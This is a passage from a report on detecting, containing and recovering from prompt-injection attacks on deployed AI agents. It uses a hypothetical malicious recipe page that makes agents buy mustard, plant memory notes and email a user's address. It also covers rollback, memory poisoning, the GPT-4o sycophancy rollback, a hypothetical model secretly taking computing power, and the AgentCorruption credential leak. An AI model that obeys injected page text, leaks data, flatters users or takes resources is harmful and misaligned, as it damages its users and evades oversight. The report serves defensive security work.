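Within one organisation, assigning the decision to take a model offline can be simple. CoSAI's example makes the incident commander accountable for it, while engineers carry it out, legal staff advise on it, and communications staff are told about it. Reaching a lawyer at night could easily take an hour, so legal staff should approve the conditions for a short pause in advance.

No incident commander has authority over the whole fleet. The lab can suspend its own service, the platform can pause the agents it hosts, and each deployer can stop its own agents. CoSAI recommends that contracts define these responsibilities across model providers, cloud services and the software that coordinates agents. For example, a contract could let the platform pause any agent for an hour but require the deployer's consent for a longer pause. The platform could then act quickly on a pattern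 it sees across customers, and the deployer, who knows which tasks are dangerous to interrupt, would decide whether the pause continues.

A disruptive decision is easier to make when its trigger is already written down. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work after judging that its unreleased Astra model had reached a "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. Its internal safety policy had committed it to pausing development of any model that reached that level. A platform could set a similar rule for deployed agents, such as pausing those that can send data if a page receives five flags and at least one test agent follows the page's instructions.

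Staff should also practise using the rule. Dehghantanha proposes time-to-contain as a measure of an agent system's security, and CoSAI recommends drills that test containment and measure response times. A platform could plant a harmless instruction on its own test page and measure how long staff take to block it and pause the right test agents.

### Limits set in advance

Responders have less to stop if compromised agents can't do much. Dehghantanha argues that operators control an agent's tools, document searches and policies, and must assume that the agent may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Excessive default permissions caused the AgentCorruption problem in Amazon's AgentCore. According to the summary in ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), an attacker could use one compromised agent to reach all the others in the same account and region.

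A spending cap limits the total loss, though it won't stop small purchases like the mustard. If each agent were capped at $20 a week, the 300 agents compromised in the first half hour could spend at most $6,000 that week.

Narrow permissions also make the decision to pause easier. If only one agent in 100 could send data outside, waiting an hour would lead to about six leaks instead of 80, and those six would cost $24,000. Pausing the whole fleet would cost $25,000, so it would no longer be worthwhile even if the attack were certain. But pausing only the 100 agents with that permission would cost about $250.

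## How are agents restored and releases recalled?

Blocking the mustard page and pausing the agents that read it prevents further damage. But compromised agents may still have the instruction in their notes, and some of the jars are already on their way. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent knows about its task from what it has changed in the world. Responders can always return an agent's knowledge to an earlier point by deleting the text that came after it, but they can reverse only some of its actions.

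An attack can change six things, and each needs a different repair.

| What the attack changed | How responders repair it | When the repair fails |
|---|---|---|
| Session (the text of the current task) | Cut everything after the last clean step, or start again | The malicious text arrived earlier than they think |
| Long-term memory | Delete the bad entries, or load an earlier copy | The agent reworded the instruction or copied it elsewhere |
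| Configuration and files | Load a saved version | Nobody saved one, or people have made good changes since |
| Credentials | Cancel the old ones and issue new ones | They overlook one, or a backup brings back an old permission |
| Model version | Switch to another version | The other version has the same weakness |
| Effects on the world | Cancel, refund or correct | Somebody has already read, spent or used the result |

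Researchers have paid little attention to these repairs. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 checkpoint systems and found three main kinds. Some save the conversation and the agent's progress through its task, some save the files it is working on, and some save a whole virtual machine, including running programs. Responders need to know which kind they have, because restoring a checkpoint that covers only the conversation leaves a malicious line in a file untouched.

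Restoring an agent also requires a clean checkpoint. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project by default. If it saved one every half hour, it would have none older than ten hours, so none would predate an attack discovered a day later.

Even a correct rollback can leave an agent insecure. Suppose the soup agent finds the mustard line in its notes, deletes it and records in its work log that the notes are clean. Someone then restores the notes from an hour earlier, before the deletion, but keeps the current log. The agent now has both the mustard line and a genuine log entry saying its notes are clean, which never existed together before the rollback.

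Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of five agent systems and restored one randomly chosen checkpoint from each run. In 67% of the 1,735 runs, the checkpoint left out some part of the agent's state that could change the outcome. In 28%, the restored parts came from different moments and were inconsistent. The one system that saved whole virtual machines had neither problem, but couldn't restore anything outside the machine. Both percentages are hazard rates, and whether an attacker could exploit a hazard depends on what the agent does next.

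Restoring files can also destroy good work. In *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an agent edited test files, and sometimes a second writer edited them afterward. Restoring the original file erased the second writer's changes. Merging the versions kept those changes when they were in a different paragraph from the agent's, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. If a family has been adding to a shared notes file all morning, responders should remove the malicious line instead of restoring yesterday's file.

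Restoring an old checkpoint can also restore old permissions. If a user approved one $30 purchase at 9:05 and the agent used that approval at 9:12, restoring the 9:05 checkpoint makes the approval look unused, so the agent could use it again. Responders should cancel such approvals before restarting the agent. After replacing credentials, they should also test that the old ones no longer work, since Cline's staff deleted the wrong credential.

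### Cleaning long-term memory

The simplest way to clean an agent's memory is to load a copy from before the attack. The owner loses little if the agent read the malicious page half an hour ago. If three months have passed, the owner loses three months of preferences and corrections.

Deleting only the bad entries avoids that loss, but responders have to find them. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for agents' memories and reports that its record of each memory's source helps most in recovering a poisoned store. Responders can use such a record to delete everything that came from the recipe page. They need it because a false memory can look like an ordinary preference, such as "The family puts this mustard in soup."

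Some entries may mix true and false information, such as a note that the man's sister is allergic to celery and that the family always buys this mustard. Deleting the note could endanger the sister, and keeping it would preserve the attack, so a person has to edit it.

Deleting by source works only if the agent recorded the source. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes how the source gets lost. An agent reads a web page, saves the main points in its own words, and later finds a note that looks like its own harmless memory. The paper proposes that any note based on untrusted text stay marked as untrusted, however the agent rewords it. If the mustard note also included the recipe page's address, responders could find the note with a single search.

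Some memory systems mark outdated entries as invalid instead of deleting them, which is useful for audits. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether agents still act on such entries. They gave five memory systems a cancelled policy and its replacement, then asked ordinary questions across nine scenarios and nine models. None of the systems enforced the cancellation in every case. Two, Graphiti with its default settings and mem0 with one setting changed, returned both policies and ranked the cancelled one higher in every scenario. Agents using those two took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

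A responder who marks the mustard note as invalid should therefore query the memory about soup, as the agent would, and check whether the note comes back. Deleting the note is safer once someone has saved a copy as evidence, but not every system makes this easy. Munirathinam found that Cognee, another memory system, didn't give outside programs the identifiers they needed to delete individual records.

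Responders often suspect that a memory is malicious without being sure. In *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) propose weakening such memories instead of deleting them. Their method makes small random changes to the numbers that represent each memory and gives a lower weight to memories that react abnormally, so the agent retrieves them less often. Useful memories can regain their weight. With an agent that handles medical records, the method cut the success rate of one class of attack by over 95%. Because the method deletes nothing, it doesn't destroy good memories by mistake, but malicious ones also remain in storage. It assumes that only a small fraction of memories are malicious.

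Whichever method they use, responders should inspect the stored memory afterwards. *MemSecBench* (2026), a set of 310 test cases, follows a malicious memory from when an agent saves it to the attempt to remove it. It scores whether the bad memory is gone and whether the good ones remain. The agent's own report doesn't count as proof of either.

### What nobody can roll back

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent doing the repair must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A sent email fails the last condition, even if the sender deletes every copy they can reach.

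They also sorted 536 tools that agents use by how far someone could undo their effects. They classed 333 as leaving nothing to undo. Of the other 203, they classed only 31 as exactly restorable and put 115 in the most severe class, which includes tools that deliver content to outsiders. This classification may still be optimistic. With help from an AI system, Sufi reviewed a sample of tools that included all 31 and rated only two in the whole sample as exactly restorable.

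When nobody can reverse an action, responders can sometimes compensate for it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) borrows a method from database design called a saga, which divides a long job into small steps and gives each one an action that offsets it. For the mustard order, that action would be a cancellation or, if the van has left, a return. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that compensation can fail and that it depends on the rules of outside services. For example, a supermarket may refuse to take back an opened jar.

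Leaked data is harder to recall. Replacing a stolen password makes the old one useless, which is nearly as good as getting it back, but nobody can do the same for a home address or a diagnosis. The people affected can only take precautions, and they need to know about the leak first.

A rollback can add to the harm, because a restored agent may have no record of what it has already done. If the soup agent ordered groceries at 9:12 and responders restore it to 9:00, it may order them again. Wu and colleagues tested this problem with 96 simulated workflows involving payments, messages and changes to online resources, each with a failure between the action and the agent's record of it. When the agent acted before recording the action, recovery went wrong in 90 workflows, typically because the agent repeated the action. When it recorded the action first, recovery went wrong in 93, because the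 agent skipped an action it had never taken.

Changing the order therefore doesn't solve the problem. Giving each payment a unique number helps, because the shop can then recognise and refuse a repeat. Another option is to record outside actions in a log that the rollback doesn't touch. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside action to the stored records that led to it, so that responders who find a bad note can list the orders and messages it caused.

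### Why restoring one agent isn't enough

Suppose the man's agent did more than buy mustard.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:10 | The man's agent reads the recipe page and saves a note that the family always uses this mustard |
| 9:15 | It writes a summary of the week's meals, including the mustard, in the file he shares with his sister |
| 9:20 | It emails the meal plan and his home address to a stranger |
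| 10:00 | His sister's agent reads the shared file and saves the mustard instruction in its own memory |
| 12:00 | The man restores his agent and its memory to a copy from 9:00 |
| 12:30 | His agent opens the shared file to plan dinner and saves the mustard instruction again |

The noon rollback of the man's agent worked perfectly, but its effect lasted only half an hour. It did not change the shared file, his sister's agent or the email. It may also have erased his agent's only record of sending the email, in which case he might never learn that a stranger has his address.

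Restoring the sister's agent as well wouldn't help while the file still contained the instruction. Both agents have to stay paused while someone saves copies of the evidence, removes the mustard from the shared file and deletes the notes from both memories. The man can ask the stranger to delete the email, but he should assume the stranger will keep his address.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) make the general case for this approach in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, an October survey of 683 papers. They argue that before responders call recovery complete, they should trace everything derived from a bad piece of state, including summaries, search indexes, saved skills, permissions, shared files and messages to outsiders. They recommend isolating these items before deleting them, to keep the evidence that connects one copy to the next.

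Recovery is harder to prove than an attack because responders have to close every path by which the instruction could return, while an attacker needs only one path that works. Chen and colleagues found plenty of work on blocking bad actions, but little evidence that existing defences repair the copies and summaries that a bad memory leaves behind. For example, stopping one mustard purchase doesn't remove the note that caused it.

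Responders can't be sure they have found every copy, so they should report how many they have found and cleaned. Suppose they trace 480 notes and files back to the mustard page, clean and test 450, and can't reach the other 30 because those are on people's own computers. They should say they have cleaned 450 of the 480 copies they know of, not that recovery is complete. Chen and colleagues also want users to be able to challenge such a finding. If the sister sees mustard in her basket a week later, her complaint should reopen the case.

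### Agents that repair their own damage

AIR is attractive because cleaning up by hand after hundreds of agents is slow. In this system, agents follow written rules to detect and repair incidents. Repairs took an average of 22 seconds for agents in a simulated household and 26 seconds for those operating a web browser.

AIR's high repair rate covers only damage that an agent could repair. In the coding tests, Xiao and colleagues marked repair as "not applicable" for 18 of the 25 kinds of incident, including posting sensitive files online and deleting them. For those 18, they measured whether AIR could prevent a repeat.

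When Xiao and colleagues removed an agent's written repair steps and left it to work out its own repair, its success rate fell from 92% to 81% in the household and from 98% to 77% in the browser. Without the steps, the agent had to reconstruct what had gone wrong before it could plan a repair. A deployer can avoid some of this work by writing down in advance how to cancel an order or withdraw a shared file. People should check the steps, because a language model asked to write them sometimes produced impossible ones, such as restoring a file that no longer existed.

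With AIR, the agent also added rules to prevent past incidents from recurring. As it did so over three rounds of the same 100 coding tasks, incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none. Because the tasks were repeated, this is better evidence that AIR prevents repeat incidents than that it would stop a new attack.

### Recalling a model

A recall withdraws a model, agent version, plug-in or package from everyone who uses it. It prevents new damage but may not repair existing damage. For example, CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update within 78 minutes, but people still had to repair crashed machines by hand. Replacing a model also leaves every agent's memory unchanged, so the new model will read the same mustard note.

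In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out an early plan for withdrawing advanced models. A lab could limit who uses a model, how often, which features it has or what people may use it for, or it could shut the model down. They advised labs to agree with customers in advance on a fallback, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff, especially where an outage could endanger people.

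An earlier model is a poor fallback if it has the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues' plan therefore allows a lab to withdraw previous versions too when it isn't clear that going back would help. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company shuts down a model that has been secretly taking computing power from other users. The company refuses to restore any earlier model until it has checked whether that model could do the same.

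The problem is especially likely with prompt injection, because older models are often easier to hijack. On Gray Swan's test, for example, attacks succeeded more than twice as often against Claude Opus 4.8 as against the newer Opus 5. Rolling back makes sense if the new version introduced the weakness. Responders can check this in minutes by having test agents on both versions open the saved copy of the malicious page.

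OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one of the best-documented model withdrawals, which did not involve an attack. An update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made the model flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and monitored its use for the next two days. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem quickly. The next day it began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users got the previous version back before paying users.

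OpenAI's response resembled the 2023 plan in several ways. It made a quick, partial correction, then returned to an earlier model and explained publicly what had happened. But O'Brien and colleagues also wanted labs to decide beforehand what would trigger a withdrawal, and OpenAI's launch checks included no test for flattery. Some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly "off", but the company released it because the measured results were good and trial users liked it. OpenAI has since promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when it can't measure them precisely.

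The withdrawal was also relatively easy because the earlier version was ready to use and didn't have the new fault, and OpenAI controlled the service. O'Brien and colleagues worried that labs would become more reluctant to withdraw models as more products came to depend on them. They noted that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had built anything on either. The GPT-4o case suggests that a lab can still act within days when it has a good replacement, but it doesn't show what a lab would do if every available version followed the mustard page.

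OpenAI's shutdowns after the Hugging Face incident came closer to that situation, because the company stopped using a whole family of models instead of going back to an earlier model in that family. It overlooked one version at first, which shows why a lab needs an up-to-date list of every version and where it runs. O'Brien and colleagues extend this to partner companies that hold a full copy of a model, because switching off the lab's own service wouldn't affect those copies.

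Nobody can recall open weights that people have downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues left open-source models out of their plan because restrictions on them would be "largely unenforceable". A lab can publish a corrected model and ask download sites to remove the old one, but each owner decides whether to switch, and some may never hear of the problem.

### Tests before restart

Before agents go back to work, responders should show them the saved mustard page again, using fake accounts. A handful of clean runs isn't enough. If the true compromise rate is p, the chance of seeing no compromises in n independent runs is:

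P(no compromises) = (1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that the compromise rate is below 1%, responders need 299 runs without a compromise. Even then, up to about 100 of 10,000 agents could follow the page's instructions if they all read it again. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 clean runs.

Passing this test may show only that the fix works on one page. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes stricter rules for deciding whether to keep a change to an agent. Under these rules, developers freeze the new version and test it on examples they didn't use while making it. For the mustard attack, these examples should include reworded instructions, other products, and instructions that arrive through memory or a shared file.

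The agent also has to remain useful. Under Lonkar's rules, developers choose which abilities to protect and decide before testing how much decline in them they will accept. If the soup agent used to complete 90% of shopping tasks, they might require it to complete at least 88% after the fix. An agent that avoided the mustard by refusing to buy any condiments would probably fail. Lonkar hasn't tried the full procedure on a real agent, but each part is a sensible precaution.

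O'Brien and colleagues recommend that outside testers help decide whether to bring back a dangerous model. They also warn that uptime guarantees in contracts could push a lab to restart too soon, so contracts should make an exception for serious incidents.

After the tests, a platform can return its agents to service in stages. Suppose responders missed the mustard note in 1% of the 10,000 agents. If the platform restarts everything at once, 100 agents may buy mustard again. If it starts with 100 agents, there is a 37% chance that none of them has the note, so a first stage without problems is weak evidence that the remaining agents are clean. A second stage of 1,000 agents would almost certainly include some with the note. If responders notice the problem then, about 11 agents with the note will have returned to service instead of 100.

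Each stage has to last long enough for the fault to appear. An agent with the mustard note may behave normally until its owner next wants soup, so a one-hour trial could easily miss it. Responders can check for the fault sooner by asking test copies of the restored agents to plan a soup dinner. The platform should begin with agents that can't spend money or send data outside, and restore those permissions last.

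## How should labs and deployers share what they know?

A lab may see hundreds of agents read the same recipe page and then order the same mustard, but it can't tell whether the customers wanted it. A household knows it didn't want the mustard, but not that 300 others didn't want it either. Each fact alone is weak evidence of an attack, but together they are close to proof.

Sharing alerts also speeds up detection. In the earlier example, a platform hosting a tenth of the agents needed about 100 minutes to collect five alerts about one page, enough to justify a closer look. By then the page had compromised about 1,000 agents across all platforms. If ten such platforms pooled their alerts, they would have five after ten minutes, with about 100 agents compromised. Three platforms would need about 33 minutes, with about 330 compromised. Because a larger pool would cover more pages, the platforms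 might have to wait for eight alerts about a page to avoid false alarms, but ten platforms would still have eight after 16 minutes.

The platforms would have to compute content hashes the same way. If one platform keeps a paragraph's punctuation and another normalizes it, the same malicious text gets two different hashes, and nobody adds the alerts together.

### Who is responsible for what

CoSAI leaves detection to the consumers of a model, along with filtering the agent's inputs and outputs and monitoring compliance. This works for a bank whose customer service agent starts behaving oddly, because the bank knows what its agent normally does. But detection would work badly for the mustard page, because it would fall to 600 households, most of which have never looked at an agent's log.

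CoSAI's framework also advises organisations to accept reports from users and alerts from vendors, agree on disclosure rules with their model vendors, and report AI vulnerabilities to providers. This helps a little, but somebody also has to compare the reports. If 40 deployers each tell a lab about one strange purchase, and 40 support agents each close a ticket, the lab has received all the evidence it needs and still doesn't know about the attack. Deployers should therefore report the damage, and labs and platforms should look for a common source.

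OWASP has a chapter on attacks involving an outside model provider, written mainly for a case in which someone has tampered with the model itself. It advises customers to:

- revoke the keys they use to reach the model, and suspend or limit their use of the provider until they can trust it again;
- recheck everything the model produced during the incident, using another provider if necessary;
- ask the provider for the root cause, the repairs it has made and a timetable for further ones;
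- review the contract, including any duty to notify customers of a breach.

Much of this would not help against the mustard attack. Replacing the key to the model leaves the agent's supermarket login unchanged. Suspending the provider stops the agent but leaves the malicious page online, and a replacement model may follow the same instruction. OWASP also suggests watching for changes in how the model answers a fixed set of test questions. Those answers would stay the same, because the attacker changed a web page and not the model.

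Rechecking past outputs is more useful, since a second model could compare each order with the customer's request. That model should see only the request and the order, or it may read the malicious line too.

A lab would serve deployers better by sending them all one account of the incident, and updating it as the facts change, than by answering each request for a root cause separately. Individual requests make sense when one customer has a problem with one provider, but if hundreds of deployers send them on the same afternoon, the lab's security staff could spend the day replying. OWASP also leaves sharing with the wider community until after the incident, which is too late to protect agents that are about to open the malicious document.

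Contracts can settle some of this in advance, but only between companies that have one. The lab probably has no contract with the supermarket, and the household has none with the search provider. Even a company that wants to warn others may be slow. In CoSAI's example of how to divide the work, legal staff are accountable for external communications. CoSAI also recommends pre-approved message templates, which would speed up a first warning.

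### AgentCorruption

A dispute between Zenity Labs and Amazon shows how long deployers can wait for information when a platform and a researcher disagree about what the researcher has found. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives Zenity Labs' dates for the dispute. Zenity's researchers found that they could obtain the cloud credentials of a publicly available agent on Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore by sending it one message. By default, those credentials gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same Amazon account and region, including source code, private conversations, memories and stored keys.

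| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity Labs reports to Amazon how an agent's credentials can leak |
| 12 January 2026 | It reports separately that the default permissions are too broad |
| 14 February | Amazon makes the credentials harder to obtain; all newly deployed agents start with the change |
| 25 February | Amazon says it is working on the cause; the default permissions stay the same |
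| 12 April | Amazon closes the first report as "informative" |
| 22 June | Zenity Labs checks again and finds the permissions unchanged |
| 29 September | It finds them much narrower, with no access to other agents' private conversations or to the store of secret keys |
| 8 October | Zenity Labs publishes |

Amazon made the first step harder after about seven weeks. It narrowed the permissions at least five months after Zenity Labs reported them. Zenity Labs doesn't know the exact date, but it was between 22 June and 29 September.

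Amazon doesn't accept that this was a vulnerability. According to Cornelißen, a spokesperson told CSO Online and The Next Web that the research described "expected and documented behavior". That position is defensible, since the permissions worked as Amazon configured them and customers could have written narrower ones. But many customers keep the defaults, and Amazon eventually changed them.

The disagreement matters to deployers because a company that sees no vulnerability has little reason to send a security notice. Deployers could have protected themselves in January by narrowing their agents' permissions, if someone had told them to. Zenity Labs' silence kept the details from attackers but left deployers uninformed for more than nine months.

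Some of them could have learned enough from Unit 42's April report on AgentCore's default permissions, or from the warning that Amazon added in response. The two teams may have examined the same permissions or only similar ones. If the permissions were the same, Amazon left them in place for at least two months after warning customers not to rely on them.

Late disclosure also makes it harder to search for past intrusions. The researchers showed that an intruder could plant instructions in other agents' long-term memories. Cornelißen points out that stolen credentials expire within hours, while a poisoned memory stays. A deployer that read the news on 8 October and kept three months of logs could search back only to early July. Zenity Labs last confirmed that the permissions were still broad on 22 June, so those logs would cover none of the period when the problem is known to have existed.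 The deployer would have to inspect the agents' memories directly. It should also check the permissions of any agent it set up before the change, because a new default often applies only to agents created afterwards.

### Why coordinated disclosure fits injection badly

Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker privately and hold back the details until there is a fix. This is called coordinated disclosure. The maker confirms the flaw, writes a patch and obtains a CVE number, a public identifier for that flaw. The maker and researcher then publish together, naming the affected versions and the version that fixes the flaw. Customers can check the number against a list of the software they run.

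Researchers normally set a deadline after which they will publish a flaw, because otherwise a slow company could keep it quiet indefinitely. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, generally allows 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center, which mediates between researchers and companies, generally allows 45. Zenity Labs waited 287 days after its first report before publishing. Companies that ignore reports also take a risk, as Cline found after ignoring repeated warnings.

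Prompt injection breaks several assumptions behind this process. If retraining a model cuts an attack's success rate from 50% to 2%, the lab could reasonably call that a fix, but the researcher could reasonably object that the attack would still succeed against 20,000 out of a million agents. They would avoid some of this argument by agreeing beforehand on a target success rate and the number of test runs needed to demonstrate it.

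Customers may also have no version number to check. Cline's notice could name the one bad release and tell users to update, but a lab that adjusts a filter on its own servers may change every customer's agent at once without changing the model's name. A deployer who reads that the problem "has been addressed" can't easily confirm it.

The same text may work on products from many companies, as LayerX's test page did on six. If one company fixes its product in a week and another takes six months, publishing after a week endangers the second company's users, but waiting six months keeps every company's customers uninformed until the slowest fix is ready.

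CVE numbers suit some injection attacks but not others. OWASP describes EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that used an email to extract private data. It has the number CVE-2025-32711 and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft patched it, and no customers were compromised. A CVE number suited EchoLeak because the attack concerned one product and depended partly on the software around the model, which Microsoft could repair.

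The mustard page works without any such weakness. CVE numbers are meant for flaws that someone can fix in a particular product, so assigning one to each affected model would produce a long list of entries that nobody could close.

Without a shared incident number, platforms may record the same attack under different names. One may call it the mustard incident, while another files it under the address of a recipe-sharing site that hosts a copy. Their staff could discuss both at the same meeting without realising they are the same attack. A shared number, linked to the hash of the malicious paragraph, would solve this problem, and nobody would have to decide whether there was a vulnerability.

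Coordinated disclosure also depends on having time before an attack. It suits a researcher who has found wording that compromises agents but has no sign that anyone is using it. Once the mustard page is live and compromising ten agents a minute, even a one-day deadline is far too long. Responders need to send a warning before they debate the underlying weakness.

### How much of the malicious text to share

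Security teams warn each other by exchanging indicators of compromise, such as the hash of a malicious file. OWASP points out that in AI incidents, prompts become indicators too. Unlike a hash, which can't infect a computer, the text of a working injection lets anyone who receives it repeat the attack by putting it on another page.

| What responders share | What recipients can do | What an attacker could gain |
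|---|---|---|
| Hash of the malicious paragraph | Find and block exact copies | A hint that it is time to reword |
| Address of the page | Block it; find agents that opened it | The full text, as long as the page is up |
| Text, to a restricted group | Test agents, improve filters, look for reworded copies | Nothing, unless someone leaks it |
| Text, to everyone | All of this, plus independent checks | Working text to copy |

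Hashes are the best thing to share in the first few minutes. Software can exchange them automatically, and they contain no personal data or usable attack, though they miss reworded copies. Sharing addresses carries some risk, because anyone could use a public list of live malicious pages to find attacks to copy. Search and page-fetching providers need the address at once, but most other people can wait until the page is down.

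If every platform automatically applies a shared block list, a false entry could cut off a legitimate supermarket from millions of agents, and a rival might submit one on purpose. Shared block lists therefore need digital signatures, so recipients can check who issued an entry, and a way for the issuer to revoke an entry that turns out to be wrong. CoSAI recommends CACAO, a standard format for response playbooks that organisations can exchange and run automatically. CACAO supports both signing and revoking playbooks.

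Labs need the text of the malicious document, because they can't test a model or train a filter with only a hash. Restricted sharing gives them the text without making it public. Security teams commonly use the Traffic Light Protocol, which CoSAI's framework also includes, to label how widely a message may be shared. Red means that only the named recipients may see it. Amber allows them to share it within their organisation and with clients who need it, green allows a wider community to see it, and clear sets no limit.

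The labels depend on trust, so each added recipient raises the risk of a leak. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the text, a group of ten has about a 10% chance of a leak and a group of 100 has about a 63% chance. A small group of labs, large platforms and search providers would cover most agents. The 600 households need to know that their agents read something malicious and what to check, but they don't need the text.

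People who share or receive a malicious prompt also have to keep it away from their own agents. For example, an email to customers that quotes the prompt could compromise the agents that summarise their inboxes. Researchers often exchange computer viruses in password-protected archives so that nobody runs one by accident, and the same practice would work for malicious prompts.

Full publication still makes sense in some circumstances. It lets outsiders check whether a lab's fix works, and it lets people who run open-weight models on their own machines test those models without belonging to any group. It also puts pressure on slow companies. If hundreds of sites have already copied the text, secrecy mostly keeps it from defenders.

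The case against publishing an attack's details is stronger for prompt injection than for ordinary software flaws. When someone publishes the details of a patched flaw, the danger falls as people install the patch. Published injection text may keep working on some models for as long as people use them, and in Gray Swan's competition, text that broke a robust model often broke weaker ones too. Responders can usually get most of the benefit of disclosure by publishing everything except the injection's wording: what the agents did, when they did it, which products the attack affected, and how owners can check their own.

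An agent's log is harder to share than the recipe page because it may record its owner's whole week, while the page contains little personal data beyond commenters' names. CoSAI recommends removing personal data from incident reports, but notes that the extra work this takes to comply with privacy rules often discourages companies from sharing anything. Sharing the page and a few totals first avoids most of that work.

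### What Conficker and Log4Shell showed

The Conficker worm began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, a month after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. Each day, infected machines calculated a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for new instructions. The worm's author could take control by registering just one of the addresses. Researchers worked out the calculation, which let defenders register the addresses first.

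Nobody could do this alone for long. Microsoft, security companies, academics and the organisations that manage internet domains formed the Conficker Working Group, which became public in February 2009. Conficker's author responded with a version that, from 1 April, generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 countries' domains. The group had only a few weeks to persuade those countries' registries to help, and most did.

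The group's own *Lessons Learned* report, published in 2011, says the group's biggest success was preventing the author from using those addresses to control the machines. It lists cleanup as the biggest failure, since millions of machines remained infected. Blocking addresses also didn't stop the newer version from receiving updates directly from other infected machines.

Blocking addresses worked because the registries didn't need anything from the owners of infected computers. The cleanup failed because it required reaching millions of those owners, and the group had no way to do that. It could see the infected machines' internet addresses, but only internet providers knew whose they were.

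A response to the mustard page would probably go the same way. A few search and page-fetching providers could block the page quickly, much as the registries did. Notes about mustard would stay in agents' memories unless the platforms, which know how to contact the agents' owners, took on the slower job of getting the notes removed. A joint response group therefore needs members who can contact victims as well as members who can block the source.

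Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs use to keep logs. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, on 24 November 2021. Details became public on 9 December, before Apache had formally released its fix, and attacks followed almost immediately. The first fix was incomplete, and Apache released several more that month.

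The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and company experts, reviewed the response to the Log4j software flaw in 2022. It found that governments and companies had shared information quickly. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, kept a public list of affected products that outsiders could add to. The board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that had used the flaw, and exploitation was lower than many experts had feared.

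Finding the component was much harder than learning about it, and Apache had no list of users to warn. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

Some people don't realise they are using an agent, and no lab or platform can contact them directly. During an attack on agents, a public list of affected products, open to corrections, could reach them. Private coordination can end without warning, as it did after 15 days with Log4Shell, so anyone sharing malicious text in confidence should have a public notice ready in case the text leaks.

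An attack on agents may not get a review of this quality, because the US Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

### Where to report

CoSAI describes a system moving from voluntary groups within each industry towards national reporting rules, alongside many small, fragmented channels. Several of these could help with the mustard attack, though each was set up for a somewhat different purpose.

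| Channel | What it can do | Its limits here |
|---|---|---|
| National response teams, such as CISA in the US and the National Cyber Security Centre in the UK | Warn the public and contact their counterparts abroad | May take days |
| Industry sharing centres (ISACs) | Pass warnings between companies in one sector, such as banking | A shared page crosses sectors; households can't join |
| Frontier Model Forum | Lets large AI companies exchange warnings | Excludes most deployers and many labs |
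| MITRE ATLAS | Catalogues methods of attack on AI systems | Describes techniques, not today's malicious page |
| AI Incident Database | Gives each incident a public entry and number | Depends largely on reports that are already public |

National teams are the natural choice to issue a public warning, but responders shouldn't count on getting one in the first few hours. In the Shai-Hulud case, CISA issued its alert eight days after programmers noticed the infected packages. For contact across borders, CoSAI points to FIRST, an international association of response teams that publishes standards for sharing indicators and coordinating disclosure.

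The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This is probably the most promising channel for warnings about malicious text, because the members run many of the most widely used models and two of them also run major search engines. But those six companies are all American, and a warning shared only among them wouldn't reach people who run agents on other labs' open-weight models.

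The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information-sharing centre, the AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security. The plan describes it as serving critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, so it might not include a recipe site or a supermarket.

MITRE, the non-profit organisation behind ATLAS, also started a scheme in October 2024 for exchanging anonymised accounts of AI incidents. OWASP recommends sending indicators and findings to ATLAS, the AI Incident Database and its own AI Exchange. These channels help people prepare for the next attack, but a platform with three alerts about a recipe page needs an answer within minutes. For sharing at that speed, CoSAI favours STIX, a standard format that lets security software read shared indicators automatically. Companies must still be willing to send and receive the data. None of the channels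 in the table is publicly known to combine alerts about one web page from rival platforms as they arrive.

### The first day

The following sequence combines advice from CoSAI and OWASP with lessons from Conficker and Log4Shell. No organisation has published or tested it in this form. Times are measured from when one platform has enough alerts to suspect the page.

| Time | Who tells whom | What they tell them |
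|---|---|---|
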